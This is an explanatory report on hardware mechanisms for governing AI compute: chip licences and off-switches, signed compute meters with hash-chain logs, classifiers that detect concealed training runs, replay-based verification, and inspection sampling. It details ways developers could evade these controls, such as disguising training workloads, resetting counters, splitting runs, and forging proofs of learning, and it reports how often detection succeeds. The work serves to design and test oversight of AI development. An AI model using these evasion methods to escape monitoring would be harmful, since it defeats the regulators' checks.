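RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, which sold processor features by licence and which RAND considered commercially viable. Intel offered it on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors. Some models shipped with accelerators and security features switched off, and a customer could later pay to activate them through the server's supplier, according to TechInsights' *It’s On Demand and Nobody Asked for It*. The features included circuits for moving data and analysing databases, and customers could buy them outright or pay according to use.

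Intel On Demand is technically fairly similar to offline licensing. Intel's documentation describes an attestation service that could authenticate the On Demand hardware and verify its "state certificate" and "meter certificate". Intel had therefore put licensing and metering into processors on general sale.

Intel now appears to have abandoned the product. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, the company archived the supporting software in November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* notes that the next generation, Xeon 6, lacks the feature. TechRadar describes adoption as narrow and inconsistent. Server buyers had complained that Intel was charging them again for circuits they already owned.

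On Demand failed commercially, but this is weak evidence about governance licences, which an issuer could provide for free. Its technical success is also limited evidence. An unlicensed Xeon still worked as an ordinary processor, so customers had much less reason to attack the licence check than the owner of a smuggled AI chip would. But the buyers' reaction does suggest that large customers dislike hardware whose functions depend on the seller's continuing permission, and an operating licence would make the whole chip depend on such permission.

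### Thousands of small off-switches

Petrie's later paper, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes replacing the single firmware check with thousands of security blocks. Each block has its own random number generator, signature checker and counter, and controls a small piece of logic that the chip needs in order to work. One block might control a switch that sends data packets left or right, and another might control a circuit that performs some of the chip's additions.

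When the chip powers on, every block's counter is at zero. Each block generates a 128-bit nonce, and a small controller on the chip collects the nonces, sends them out and distributes the licences that come back. The blocks check every licence themselves, so the controller can be an ordinary, untrusted component. A block's counter then falls by one for each operation the block permits. When the counter reaches zero, the block stops performing its function and the chip's results become faulty. Busy blocks would run out first, so the issuer would have to base allowances on the busiest ones.

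This would take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The design allows 40,000 transistors for the whole block, so ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Ansari objects that 40,000 transistors looks tight once a designer adds hardening against attack. Attackers can inject faults (also called glitches) or learn a circuit's secrets from its power use or timing. Experience with smartcards and payment terminals suggests that defences against these attacks take substantial area, power and design effort. Petrie lists several of these defences, including glitch detectors and duplicate counters, but the transistor estimate doesn't itemise them.

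Part of this objection doesn't apply to the design's main type of block, which stores only a public key and so contains no secret for an attacker to extract. These blocks still need protection against glitches, but the chip has room for some. If hardening made each block five times larger, 10,000 of them would take up 2.5% of the chip, and 2,000 would still fit in the original 0.5%. Engineering may be a more serious problem than area, since designers would have to fit thousands of blocks into the chip's critical paths without slowing it down. Blocks could also fail. If each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of failing, about 1% of chips would contain a failed block. Petrie expects chip makers to manage this risk with methods they already use for other components.

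The benefit of having so many blocks depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a chip needs all 10,000, and an attacker can bypass any one of them without damage 99.9% of the time. If the blocks fail independently, the chance of unlocking the whole chip is 0.999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about one in 22,000. But an attacker who finds a logical flaw shared by every block, or who steals a signing key, could unlock them all.

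Petrie therefore proposes mixing several types of block on each chip. One replaces the random number generator with a licence counter in permanent memory, which would need about 2,000 bits for daily licences over five years. Another uses secret keys that the chip shares with the issuer, in case quantum computers break the public-key method. A third uses no cryptography and instead stores 10,000 secret bits that the issuer also knows. Each licence must reveal the 50 bits specified by the nonce. After 100 monthly or emergency licences, up to half the secret would be exposed, and Petrie estimates that an attacker would then need about a year of guessing to forge a licence. The second and third types store secrets, so Ansari's point about hardening applies fully to them.

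### Thirty-day and one-year licences

The length of a licence determines how long a diverted chip can run after the issuer stops renewing it. The Malaysian smuggling case involved 2,400 chips. If each sustained 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second and the smuggler moved them just after renewal, with their allowances intact, then under a 30-day licence they could perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations before they stopped, a quarter of the EU's threshold for high-impact models. Under a one-year licence, they would pass the threshold after four months and could reach three times the threshold before they stopped.

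These figures assume that the issuer learns of the diversion before the next renewal. If a shell company keeps applying and the issuer keeps approving, the chips will keep running under either licence. If the issuer discovered the diversion after six months, the 30-day licences would end within another 30 days, but the one-year licences would last another six months. If discovery took 11 months, the difference would almost disappear. Short licences are therefore much more useful when the issuer can detect diversion quickly, such as through a location check at each renewal.

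Short licences also expose honest users to more interruptions. An owner might have 10,000 chips whose licences expire on evenly spread dates, and renew each licence on its last day. If the issuer's service went down for three days, about 1,000 chips would stop under 30-day licences, compared with about 80 under one-year licences. In a large training run, where chips wait for one another's results, even a few stopped chips could delay the rest. The owner could avoid this by renewing early. For example, renewing 30-day licences every 20 days could keep the chips running through a ten-day failure.

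In both of Petrie's designs, a chip that loses power also loses whatever remains of its current allowance. This makes smuggling harder, because chips have to be unplugged to be shipped. With nonce-based licences, they would arrive with no allowance, however long the original licence was, and the smuggler would need to obtain new ones. But an honest data centre that lost power would also need a new licence for every chip before it could restart, and if it had lost its network connection too, a one-year licence would be no more help than a 30-day one. Licences stored in advance, as in the firmware design, would let either the data centre or the smuggler restart the chips without obtaining new ones.

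*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* tends to favour short licences. It suggests they should last long enough, perhaps days, for an owner to restore communication by another route, and most of its calculations assume that blocks renew their licences once or twice a day. At that rate a diverted chip would be useful only briefly, but the licensing service would have to be about as dependable as the data centre's electricity supply.

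### Renewal in isolated data centres

Military, government and commercial data centres that have no connection to outside networks could still use licensed chips, because the chip itself checks the licence. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes delivering licences physically when no connection is available. For numbered licences, Petrie suggests that the owner could collect the chips' identifiers and send them to the regulator by email or through a web portal. The identifiers never change, so after the first application nothing new would have to leave the site.

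Nonces are more awkward because the site has to release fresh data at every renewal. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip, which roughly fits a chip with 1,000 security blocks or slightly fewer, and acknowledges that operators may worry about leaks. With 10,000 blocks, each chip would output 160 kilobytes, and a site with 100,000 chips would have to export 16 gigabytes. That would fit on a portable drive, but a security officer would have trouble confirming that the drive held only nonces, because random numbers look much like encrypted data. Isolated sites would therefore have good reason to ask for longer licences or numbered ones, which would give the issuer less control over the chips that are hardest for it to observe.

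*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in its proposed "Compute Pause Button", a set of measures for stopping dangerous training runs worldwide. If issuers stopped renewing everyone's licences, the same delay would apply, because each chip would keep running until its existing allowance ran out. With one-year licences, some would run for most of a year.

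### What anyone has built

In 2024, Petrie roughly estimated that a chip maker could develop a firmware proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. The task seemed simpler than limiting cryptocurrency mining, as Nvidia had done in 2021, because the chip would not have to tell one type of work from another. But in April 2026, Ansari found no working prototype.

Work published later in 2026 develops ideas related to the licence but has not produced a licensed chip. Ma and Forzani have only simulated their throttles, and they leave the cryptographic check that would trigger the throttles to other designs. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes that people affected by an AI agent could vote with a special currency on whether it should keep running, with a signed compute licence to enforce the result. The paper presents a mathematical model and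 assumes that the licensing hardware is available.

Prototypes are probably lacking partly because outsiders can't run the firmware version on the chips that matter most. A researcher with a working licence check would need Nvidia's signature to run it on an H100. Security blocks are easier to study independently, since a university could put a few on a small test chip. That would show whether a block works and how well it resists attack, but only a major chip designer could find out how 10,000 of them would affect the speed and manufacturing yield of a leading AI chip.

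## Designs for counting and logging the computing a chip has done

A licence for a set number of operations is only as reliable as the counter that measures them. Even without a licence, a reliable counter could show a regulator how much work a chip had done. AI chips already contain many counters, but chipmakers designed these to help programmers find out why a job runs slowly.

### What existing counters record

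The H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and power, according to Ansari. It also counts traffic over NVLink and PCIe, which connect a GPU to other GPUs and to its host computer. Owners can read many of these counters through DCGM, Nvidia's management software for data-centre GPUs.

DCGM mostly reports averages over an interval, by default one second, such as the fraction of cycles in which the tensor cores, the circuits that multiply matrices, were active. Nvidia's *Profiling* guide explains that a reading of 20% could mean a fifth of the chip was fully busy the whole time, or the whole chip was busy for a fifth of the time. To estimate how many operations the chip performed, an auditor would also need its clock speed and its operations per cycle, which depend on the number format.

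The energy counter keeps a running total of the energy used since the driver was last reloaded, according to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, which lists what Fleet Intelligence gathers. An owner can therefore restart the count by reloading the driver.

An administrator can also pause the collection of most activity readings, and DCGM then returns blank values. Nvidia recommends doing this when a programmer needs the same counters for a debugging tool, so a gap in the record may have an innocent cause. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) say that anyone with privileged control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that the H100 has no built-in way to seal a log against changes. The readings are adequate for an owner monitoring its own chips, but they are weak evidence against one who wants to hide how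 busy the chips are.

### What a trustworthy meter adds

O'Gara and colleagues propose that each chip sign its measurements with its own key. The signature would protect a reading after it left the meter, but the count itself would also need protection. They specify that users must not be able to change the count and that it should reset only in permitted circumstances, such as when a licence is renewed. They suggest counting arithmetic operations, instructions, tensor-core use and the volume of data moved to memory or off the chip.

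The counter must be large enough not to overflow. At 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, a 32-bit counter would return to zero after about 11 microseconds, and a 64-bit counter after about 13 hours. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) allows 96 bits, which would last more than six million years.

The count must also survive a loss of power. If a chip saved its total once an hour, an owner could cut the power every 59 minutes and the saved total would never rise. A designer could prevent this by having the chip add the most computing it could do in the next hour to the saved total before starting work, then correct the total to the actual amount when the hour ends. Cutting the power early would then leave the saved total too high, so the owner would have no reason to do it.

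Each reading needs a sequence number that can only go up, so that a missing reading leaves a gap in the numbering. The chip can then link the readings in a hash chain, a log in which each entry contains the hash of the one before.

### A three-entry log

Suppose a chip works continuously at 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second and makes one entry a day:

| Sequence number | Running total of operations | Hash of previous entry |
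|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> | Fixed starting value |
| 2 | 6.9 × 10<sup>19</sup> | Hash of entry 1 |
| 3 | 1.04 × 10<sup>20</sup> | Hash of entry 2 |

The owner can keep these entries on an ordinary disk. The chip's protected memory needs to hold only the running total, the latest sequence number and the hash of the latest entry. When an auditor sends a nonce, the chip signs it together with those three values.

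If the owner lowers the total in entry 2, the hash of that entry changes and no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. The owner could change entry 3 to match, but its hash would then differ from the one the chip has signed. Deleting entry 2 leaves a gap in the sequence and breaks the chain in the same way. It also hides little, because the total in entry 3 includes the work done on day 2.

Deleting entry 3 is harder to spot, since entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. This is why the auditor needs a fresh signature from the chip. The signed sequence number is 3, so the auditor knows that the last entry is missing.

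One signature covers the whole history, however long it is. But the log omits any work the meter failed to count. An owner could also withhold the logs of entire chips, so the auditor would need a separate list of the owner's chips.

### Adding up a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations

US Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, until another order revoked it in January 2025. On chips that each deliver 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a run of that size takes:

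10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the developer would need about 32,000 chips. Each chip's meter would rise by 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup>, about 1/32,000 of the threshold. A chip that ran a chatbot for 90 days at the same rate would show the same increase.

Adding up the readings from all the developer's chips gives only an upper limit on the size of any single run. At this rate, a developer with 10,000 chips could perform at most 3.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 90 days, which would rule out a 10<sup>26</sup> run. But 100,000 busy chips would show a total of 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the developer could have completed anywhere from zero to three such runs.

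The developer could label each reading with its job, but an auditor would have to trust the labels. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who says that 80% of a data centre is running finished models when the whole facility is training one. A developer could also present one long run as several unrelated short ones.

Their solution is to attach the count to the data that chips exchange. It requires a trusted component, the Interlock, through which everything entering or leaving a chip must pass. The Interlock is part of one version of the flexHEG design, and works as follows:

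1. The owner turns the chip off and on again to clear its memory. The Interlock generates a new session identifier and sets the chip's count to zero.
2. The count rises as the chip works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the Interlock attaches its log, which lists every session it knows of and the highest count it has seen for each.
4. The receiving chip's Interlock adds any new sessions to its own log. For sessions it already has, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

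When the finished model leaves the cluster, the counts in its log add up to the total work that could have contributed to it.

Keeping a separate count for each session prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only one total, B's total would be 3,000, and A would add that to its own 2,000, making 5,000. With separate counts, A's log shows 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. The error would be far worse in real training, where chips combine their results thousands of times. If two chips added each other's totals at every exchange, ten exchanges would inflate the count about a thousandfold.

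At 28 bytes per session, the log would take up about 0.9 megabytes for 32,000 chips and 28 megabytes for a million. A full record of what each chip did would be much larger. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that describing each operation on a block of data would take 10 kilobytes a second per chip, which comes to about 2.5 petabytes for 32,000 chips over the 90-day run.

A developer could try to evade the scheme by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips and loading the model again as if it were ordinary data, so that the new log would start from zero. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the Interlock record the size and hash of all data from outside. An auditor could later confirm where the data came from, or the Interlock could accept only data whose hash someone had recorded at least three months earlier. If each run were limited to 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a developer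 who wanted to reach 10<sup>27</sup> this way would need ten runs with nine three-month waits between them, which would take more than two years.

Long delays would be impractical for a chatbot, which must answer new messages immediately. The Interlock could let in small amounts of unexplained data as long as it kept a running total of them. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, so it would stand out among typed questions. But work done on chips without an Interlock would not be logged, and its results would arrive as outside data. The same problem arises if a developer splits a run among several data centres, only some of which have meters.

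### Which operations to count

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) noted that no standard method existed for measuring and reporting computing use. A meter would need one, because different methods can give quite different totals for the same run.

A chip-second does not correspond to a fixed number of operations, partly because a chip's speed depends on the number format. An H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones. At the same efficiency, a developer who switched to 8-bit training would reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations in half the chip-seconds. A regulator could count every operation equally, or could weight each by its number of bits so that the switch would not change how fast the total rose. US export rules already weight operations this way when measuring a chip's performance.

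Sparsity could change the count by another factor of two. Some chips can skip half the multiplications in a matrix if the values follow a pattern with enough zeros, and the meter could either include or leave out the skipped multiplications.

A meter would also count repeated work. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and compute them again later. If they recompute all of them, the chips perform about a third more operations than the usual estimate from the model's size and the amount of training data. A meter could therefore read 1.33 × 10<sup>26</sup> for a run that the developer honestly reported as 10<sup>26</sup>. Work repeated after a crash would add to the reading too. A legal threshold would need to specify whether repeated work counts.

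A meter on the tensor cores alone would count most of the operations in a normal training run. Monfared and colleagues cite analyses in which matrix multiplication accounts for over 90% of the floating-point operations in large language models. A developer could avoid the meter by moving that work to the chip's ordinary cores, but training would be much slower. Counting idle time as work is less of a problem because a waiting chip performs no operations, but some existing measurements would still include that time. Nvidia's measure of processor activity, for example, includes time spent waiting for data from memory.

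### Privacy of the readings

Performance counters can also leak information about a customer's work when the chip is not in confidential mode. NIST's *CVE-2018-6260 Detail*, an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes how Nvidia's counters could expose data from applications running on the GPU to an attacker with access to the same machine. Nvidia now lets administrators block ordinary users from reading the counters. This protects customers from one another, but the administrator still controls access to the counters.

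A governance meter could release much less data than DCGM, which can take ten readings a second, or about 78 million in 90 days. An auditor checking a compute threshold needs only the final total. The chip could also withhold the total and sign a statement that it was below 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Petrie and Aarne also suggest keeping detailed logs on site, like an aircraft's black box, and opening them only after an incident. Regulators could instead receive the logs after a delay, when the developer's methods are less commercially sensitive.

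### Reporting a total or enforcing a cap

If a meter only reports, the chip keeps running no matter how high the total gets. The owner and the regulator can resolve any errors in the count afterwards. As with attestation, the scheme needs a penalty for owners who don't report.

A meter that enforces a cap stops the chip when its count reaches a limit, as an expired licence would. It does this even if the count is wrong. Ansari notes that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose tamper-proof caps of this kind.

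Choosing a cap for individual chips is also difficult. A cap of 3.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per chip would stop the 32,000-chip run at 90 days. But an owner with 100,000 chips could complete the same 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 29 days, using only a third of each chip's cap. A chip that only answered chatbot users would also stop after 90 days. To limit training runs specifically, the cap would have to apply to a linked total like the one in Petrie and Aarne's log.

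Caps also need stronger physical protection than reporting does. Petrie and Aarne argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for reporting, because an inspector can discover the damage later. For a cap, they want the enclosure to disable the chip permanently before an attacker can get past the meter.

### What exists so far

The evidence for governance meters is mostly theoretical. Ansari found no functional prototype of on-chip metering for AI as of April 2026. Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution power measurements from outside the chip. Such measurements could help check a meter. At 700 watts per chip, the example run would use about 49 gigawatt-hours, so a much lower electricity reading would be hard to reconcile with that run. But power gives only a rough estimate of the number of operations.

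Intel On Demand, a discontinued licensing scheme for server processors, included the closest thing to a signed meter on general sale. Intel's documentation describes a "meter certificate" containing the processor's identity, a counter of powered-on time that only goes up, and a separate counter for each licensed feature. The processor could sign a hash of the memory holding the certificate. According to the Linux kernel documentation, software could read the certificate through the operating system's interface but not write to it.

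However, Intel's counters measured time, by default in seconds, and not operations. They also had no way to link the work of several processors.

Monfared and colleagues tested a way to measure GPU activity without trusting any counter. A verifier sends the GPU a new problem, such as a large matrix multiplication or a search for a number with a particular hash, and times the answer. If the GPU is busy with other work, the answer should arrive late. Another test has the GPU hash data that should be in its own memory, which takes longer if the data is elsewhere. When the researchers ran these tests alongside realistic workloads, including language models, the delays revealed meaningful patterns of use.

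The results of puzzles sent to a GPU are heuristic indicators of its use, not proof. The puzzles show how busy the GPU is when it receives them, so a verifier would have to keep sending them to estimate its use over 90 days. Some puzzles also consume considerable power. Because the method does not depend on a trusted chip identity, an owner might be able to solve the puzzles on a spare, undeclared GPU while the declared one continued training.

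## Experiments in verifying what a chip was used for

A meter can show how much work a chip did without showing what kind. To check a rule on training, a regulator would also need to know whether the chip was training a model, whether a training run was the one its developer declared, and whether the developer ran anything else, each of which requires a different kind of evidence.

### What the 95% figure measured

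Governance papers most often cite a result of 95% accuracy on the MIT Supercloud dataset, which contains records from a university supercomputer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) presents it as accuracy at distinguishing AI workloads, and Ansari presents it as accuracy at identifying AI training, but the experiment tested something narrower than either.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, ran 3,430 training jobs and labelled each with the neural network it used, out of 26 variants of ten networks. They recorded seven readings from each GPU, covering utilisation, memory, temperature and power but not network traffic. Their best classifier correctly identified the variant from about a minute of readings 93% of the time. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*,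 summarised the readings from each whole job instead of a single minute and exceeded 95% accuracy.

Every labelled job was AI training, so the classifier was never tested on distinguishing training from other work, such as weather forecasting or inference (running a finished model). The researchers also ran the jobs themselves, and nobody tried to disguise one. The test may have been a little easy too, because recordings from the same job could have ended up in both the training and test sets. Weiss and colleagues describe no step to prevent this when they split the 19,481 GPU recordings. None of this mattered much for their purpose, which was to help supercomputing centres run efficiently, but the 95% figure is very weak evidence of whether the classifier could catch a developer who is hiding a training run.

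*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed workload classification that is hard to game as an unsolved problem. In April 2026, Ansari still found no systematic tests of classifiers against evasion, and no published false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Three papers published between June and October 2026 have begun to address these problems.

### Telling training from inference

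Training and inference differ physically. In inference, data passes forward through the model once. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how to change the model's weights (the numbers it learns), and then an update that changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes roughly three times as much as running the model on it.

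In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) looked for these differences in nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power, temperature, memory use and traffic to the host computer. They sampled the readings once a second while running 162 workloads on nine GPU models. A random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy.

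The classifier also wrongly flagged 3.1% of the non-training samples. If that rate held for 100,000 chips running chatbots, it would be flagging about 3,100 of them at any moment. A regulator could raise the threshold for a flag, but would then miss more real training, or could treat a flag only as a reason to investigate further.

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they disguised training workloads and retrained the classifier to detect them. They tested 20 families of disguise, leaving each one out of the classifier's training data in turn. The classifier caught an average of 92.2% of the disguises it had not been trained on. It did worst, catching 43–87%, when the evader had studied a copy of the previous classifier. It caught at least 99.6% of disguises spread over several GPUs, because traffic between the chips gave it more evidence. These multi-GPU results are more relevant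 to frontier training, although the largest machine tested had eight GPUs.

A cloud company can read the counters on its own machines, so a customer has little chance to falsify them. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that when the chip's owner is the one being checked, the classifier works only if the chip protects and signs its readings.

A regulator could instead bring its own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million samples a second. Their classifier used five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. The weight update was the clearest sign of training, because the chip then mostly waits for memory and draws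 less power. The researchers ensured that every training recording contained a complete update, which an inspector could not arrange.

The researchers also tried four disguises, which cut training speed by 28% to 69%. At those speeds, a 90-day run would take 125 to 290 days. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed ordinary inference with training that updated only a small add-on to the model. A classifier trained on the other three disguises detected this one 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% once the researchers added a rule to detect the dip in power during updates.

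In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied whether one power meter for a whole site could detect AI training, since putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, about once a second. The site's total power draw therefore rises and falls in a rhythm that inference lacks. Because the rhythm drifts, they used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy for tracking a tone as its pitch changes. The meter would need to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second.

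With a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window, an honest site would trigger about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues so combined the results from all the windows to judge the run as a whole, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% over a day. Of the eight disguises they simulated, only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step prevented detection in most windows. Its strongest form went undetected for a whole day in 13% of runs. In a small real training experiment, training with that form took 93% more computing to reach the same result.

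| Experiment | Sensor | Tested on | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Built-in GPU readings | Nine GPU models, up to eight GPUs together | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on the GPU's power cables | One H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected; at least 98% with the added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power meter for the whole site | Simulated data centre | At least 96% of five-minute windows detected | 27% of windows detected; 87% of runs within a day |

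The site meter is the most practical of the three sensors but has the weakest evidence behind it. All the power data came from a model rather than a real site, and Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part of that model themselves. The meter also detects training only indirectly, through a rhythm in power use. Some large batches of inference might produce a similar rhythm, and so might a small training run that the rules allow. Batteries between the chips and the meter could smooth the rhythm away, and an operator might install them anyway to protect the electricity grid.

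### Replaying part of a training run

Knowing that a site is training a model doesn't tell a regulator whether the run used the declared data or stayed under the declared size. The main way to check is to repeat some of the work. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a procedure for this:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights. It also records the settings, the order of the data and a hash of each batch of data.
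2. The verifier checks that the starting weights look random, or that they come from an earlier run with its own proof.
3. The verifier picks some pairs of neighbouring snapshots, loads the earlier one of each pair and repeats the training steps between them.
4. If the result is close enough to the later snapshot, the segment passes.

If a developer saved 100 snapshots of a trillion-parameter model during a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the weights alone would take up 200 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. Saving the running averages that guide each update, which is also necessary, could make the total several times larger. Replaying five of the 100 segments between snapshots would take 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or about 145 days on 1,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. If the developer had falsified one segment, five random replays would have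 only a 5% chance of including it. Jia and colleagues instead replay the segments in which the weights changed most, since they expect forgeries there, but later researchers found ways to forge proofs that pass this check.

Jia and colleagues mainly wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, in which a thief has the finished weights but not the training history. Verification for governance is harder because the party being checked is the developer, who knows the true history and may be willing to use more computing power to forge a false one than the original training run required.

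*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed using records made by the chip itself to verify training runs. At random moments, the chip's firmware would hash the part of the model in its memory and store the hash where the owner could not change it. The developer would keep a training transcript, consisting of the data, settings and intermediate weights. For each hash that inspectors found on a chip, the developer would have to provide a transcript of the training that produced those weights. An undeclared run would leave hashes that did not match the transcripts of the declared runs.

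Shavit suggests two rules to make forgery harder. Developers would log a hash of their data and settings before training, when they cannot yet know which weights the chip will record. They would also generate the starting weights by an agreed method, so that nobody could present one long run as several short ones. It isn't clear how developers could log the data in advance for reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts produce much of it. This is a serious gap because reinforcement learning is now a standard part of frontier training.

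Shavit did not claim to have a secure protocol, and left open the problem of proving that a transcript is the true one. A successful replay shows only that the declared program gives the declared result. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a program could look like training but only copy in weights computed elsewhere, so verifiers would also need to inspect the code. The firmware also cannot easily distinguish a training job from a climate simulation, so Shavit would exempt some chips from logging until better classifiers exist. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that logging weights on chips could be feasible in one to five years.

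Replay can also apply to workloads other than training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes rerunning a random sample of a chatbot's prompts, or segments of a physics simulation, so that a verifier could check everything a site declares.

### Why honest replays disagree

Two GPUs can run the same training program on the same data and end up with different weights because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, each 0.4 is lost in rounding and the answer is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, the total is 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models split them differently. The small discrepancies grow over many training steps.

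A verifier therefore has to allow some difference between the replay and the snapshot, enough that honest developers pass but not so much that forgers do too. The published attacks on proof-of-learning have exploited this allowance.

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a way to remove the differences that arise when a trainer and an auditor run the same training on different types of GPU. The trainer computes with more digits than the model needs and rounds after each operation. When a value falls near the boundary between rounding up and rounding down, the trainer records which way it was rounded, and the auditor rounds it the same way. In tests on three types of Nvidia GPU, the trainer and auditor got exactly the same weights.

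Exact agreement lets the two sides compare hashes instead of whole models. If their final hashes differ, they can find the first step where they disagree by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 17 comparisons for 100,000 saved steps. The researchers estimate that comparing the weights at every step would take more than 140 times as much storage.

However, the larger of the two models tested had 117 million parameters, about 1/8,500 as many as a trillion-parameter model. The trainer also had to compute in 64-bit arithmetic, whereas frontier developers use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers for speed. The auditor repeats the entire training run, so an audit takes at least as much computing as the training did.

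*OVIG* (2026) goes back to partial replay with a tolerance. A customer publishes the starting model, the data, the training settings and how far a replayed result may differ from the original. After the company doing the training commits to its full series of snapshots, a random draw selects the segments that a committee will replay. The company gets paid only if every selected segment passes. This could work well for a customer buying computing from a stranger, but a state training a prohibited model would care little about losing a fee, so a treaty would need some other penalty.

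### How many chips to inspect

Even a perfect replay covers only what the developer declared. Inspectors could look for undeclared training by checking randomly chosen chips for traces of it, such as the weight hashes in Shavit's scheme.

Suppose 1% of a country's chips hold evidence of a violation. One random check misses it 99% of the time, and *n* checks all miss it with probability 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>. More generally, if a fraction *f* of chips hold evidence and inspectors want to find at least one of them with probability *p*, they need

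*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *f*)

For *p* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.01, this gives 298.1, so the inspectors need 299 checks. The number rises quickly as violations become rarer:

| Share of chips with evidence | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The total number of chips doesn't appear in the formula, but it affects the share of them that a run uses. A run on 1,000 chips uses 1% of a stock of 100,000 and 0.01% of a stock of 10 million.

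The formula assumes that inspectors have a complete list of chips and choose from it at random, and that the owner can't swap or clean a chip after learning it has been chosen. If a violator uses chips missing from the list, inspectors won't find them however many chips they check. Shavit therefore wants governments to track every AI chip from the factory onwards.

It also assumes that checking a chip used in a violation always reveals the violation. In Shavit's scheme a check might miss it, because chips record weights only occasionally. If a chip took a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in a month-long run would have at least one, and inspectors would need 314 checks instead of 299. At one every 100 days, only 26% of the chips would have one, and inspectors would need 1,155 checks. Snapshots taken before a run passes the legal limit don't show a violation, so Shavit calculates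 the odds only for runs that reach twice the limit.

Shavit calculates that, with 100,000 H100s to monitor, 771 checks a year would give inspectors a 90% chance of detecting a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations within 30 days. With ten million H100s, they would need about 77,000 checks a year. These figures assume that the violator's chips run at full speed. At a more realistic 40% of full speed, the violator would need two and a half times as many chips, so inspectors would need correspondingly fewer checks.

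Shavit also estimated the staff needed for a worldwide system, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The system would need 232,000 checks a year, which would take 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. The workload looks manageable if the list of chips is reliable, but compiling that list is probably harder than checking the chips.

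### Checking without seeing the model

Developers will resist any check that exposes their weights, data or methods. Slow power and temperature readings contain none of these directly, which is part of their appeal. Faster sensors are riskier. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of neural networks, and even users' text. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked nearly as well with 1/256 of the samples, so a regulator could choose a much slower sensor, though they did not test how much information it would still leak.

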